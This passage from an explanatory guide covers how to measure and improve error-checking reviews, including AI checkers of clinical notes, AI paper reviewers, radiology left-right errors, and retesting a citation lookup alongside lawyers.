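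Listing facts before checking them can help with omissions. Fox and colleagues tried new wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement on AI checkers, but none of these made the checkers useful for finding facts missing from a note. The checkers did better when they first listed what the patient and doctor had said and then looked for each fact in the note. The best version still flagged only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The study did not test whether listing facts first also helps people.

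Software can also do work that people rarely have time for. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. Several said the AI had opened a paper's code and found problems in it, which they would not expect a human reviewer to do. In the radiology study, a language model caught 94% of the left-right mix-ups, while the two residents caught 39% and 28%, so software is a promising second check for this type of error.

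If reviewers miss errors because they lack knowledge, a specialist is a better choice. McAleese and colleagues thought some of their programmers had missed bugs because they did not know a particular software library well enough. A specialist's time is expensive, but the ranking by error type lets an organisation send the specialist only the relevant passages.

#### Retesting

A new check's catch rate alone doesn't show how many additional errors it will catch. Suppose the lawyers already catch two of the ten unsupported citations, and a lookup catches five. Five still escape if the lookup catches the lawyers' two and three others, but only three escape if it catches five that the lawyers missed. The escape rate could therefore fall from 80% to anywhere between 30% and 50%, depending on how much the two checks' misses overlap.

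The evaluator should therefore test the lawyers and the lookup together, with the same definitions and the same measure as before. The errors should be new, because the people who designed the lookup may have fitted it to the old ones. The test should also include plenty of correct citations, so the evaluator can count false alarms. It should cover the other types of error too, because lawyers who know that someone else is checking the citations may read the rest of the summary more carefully, or may read all of it less carefully.

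The ranking will probably change. If checkers still miss four of ten unsupported citations after the lookup, the total cost of those errors falls from $40,000 to $20,000. Missing exceptions, at $30,000, are then the next type to work on.
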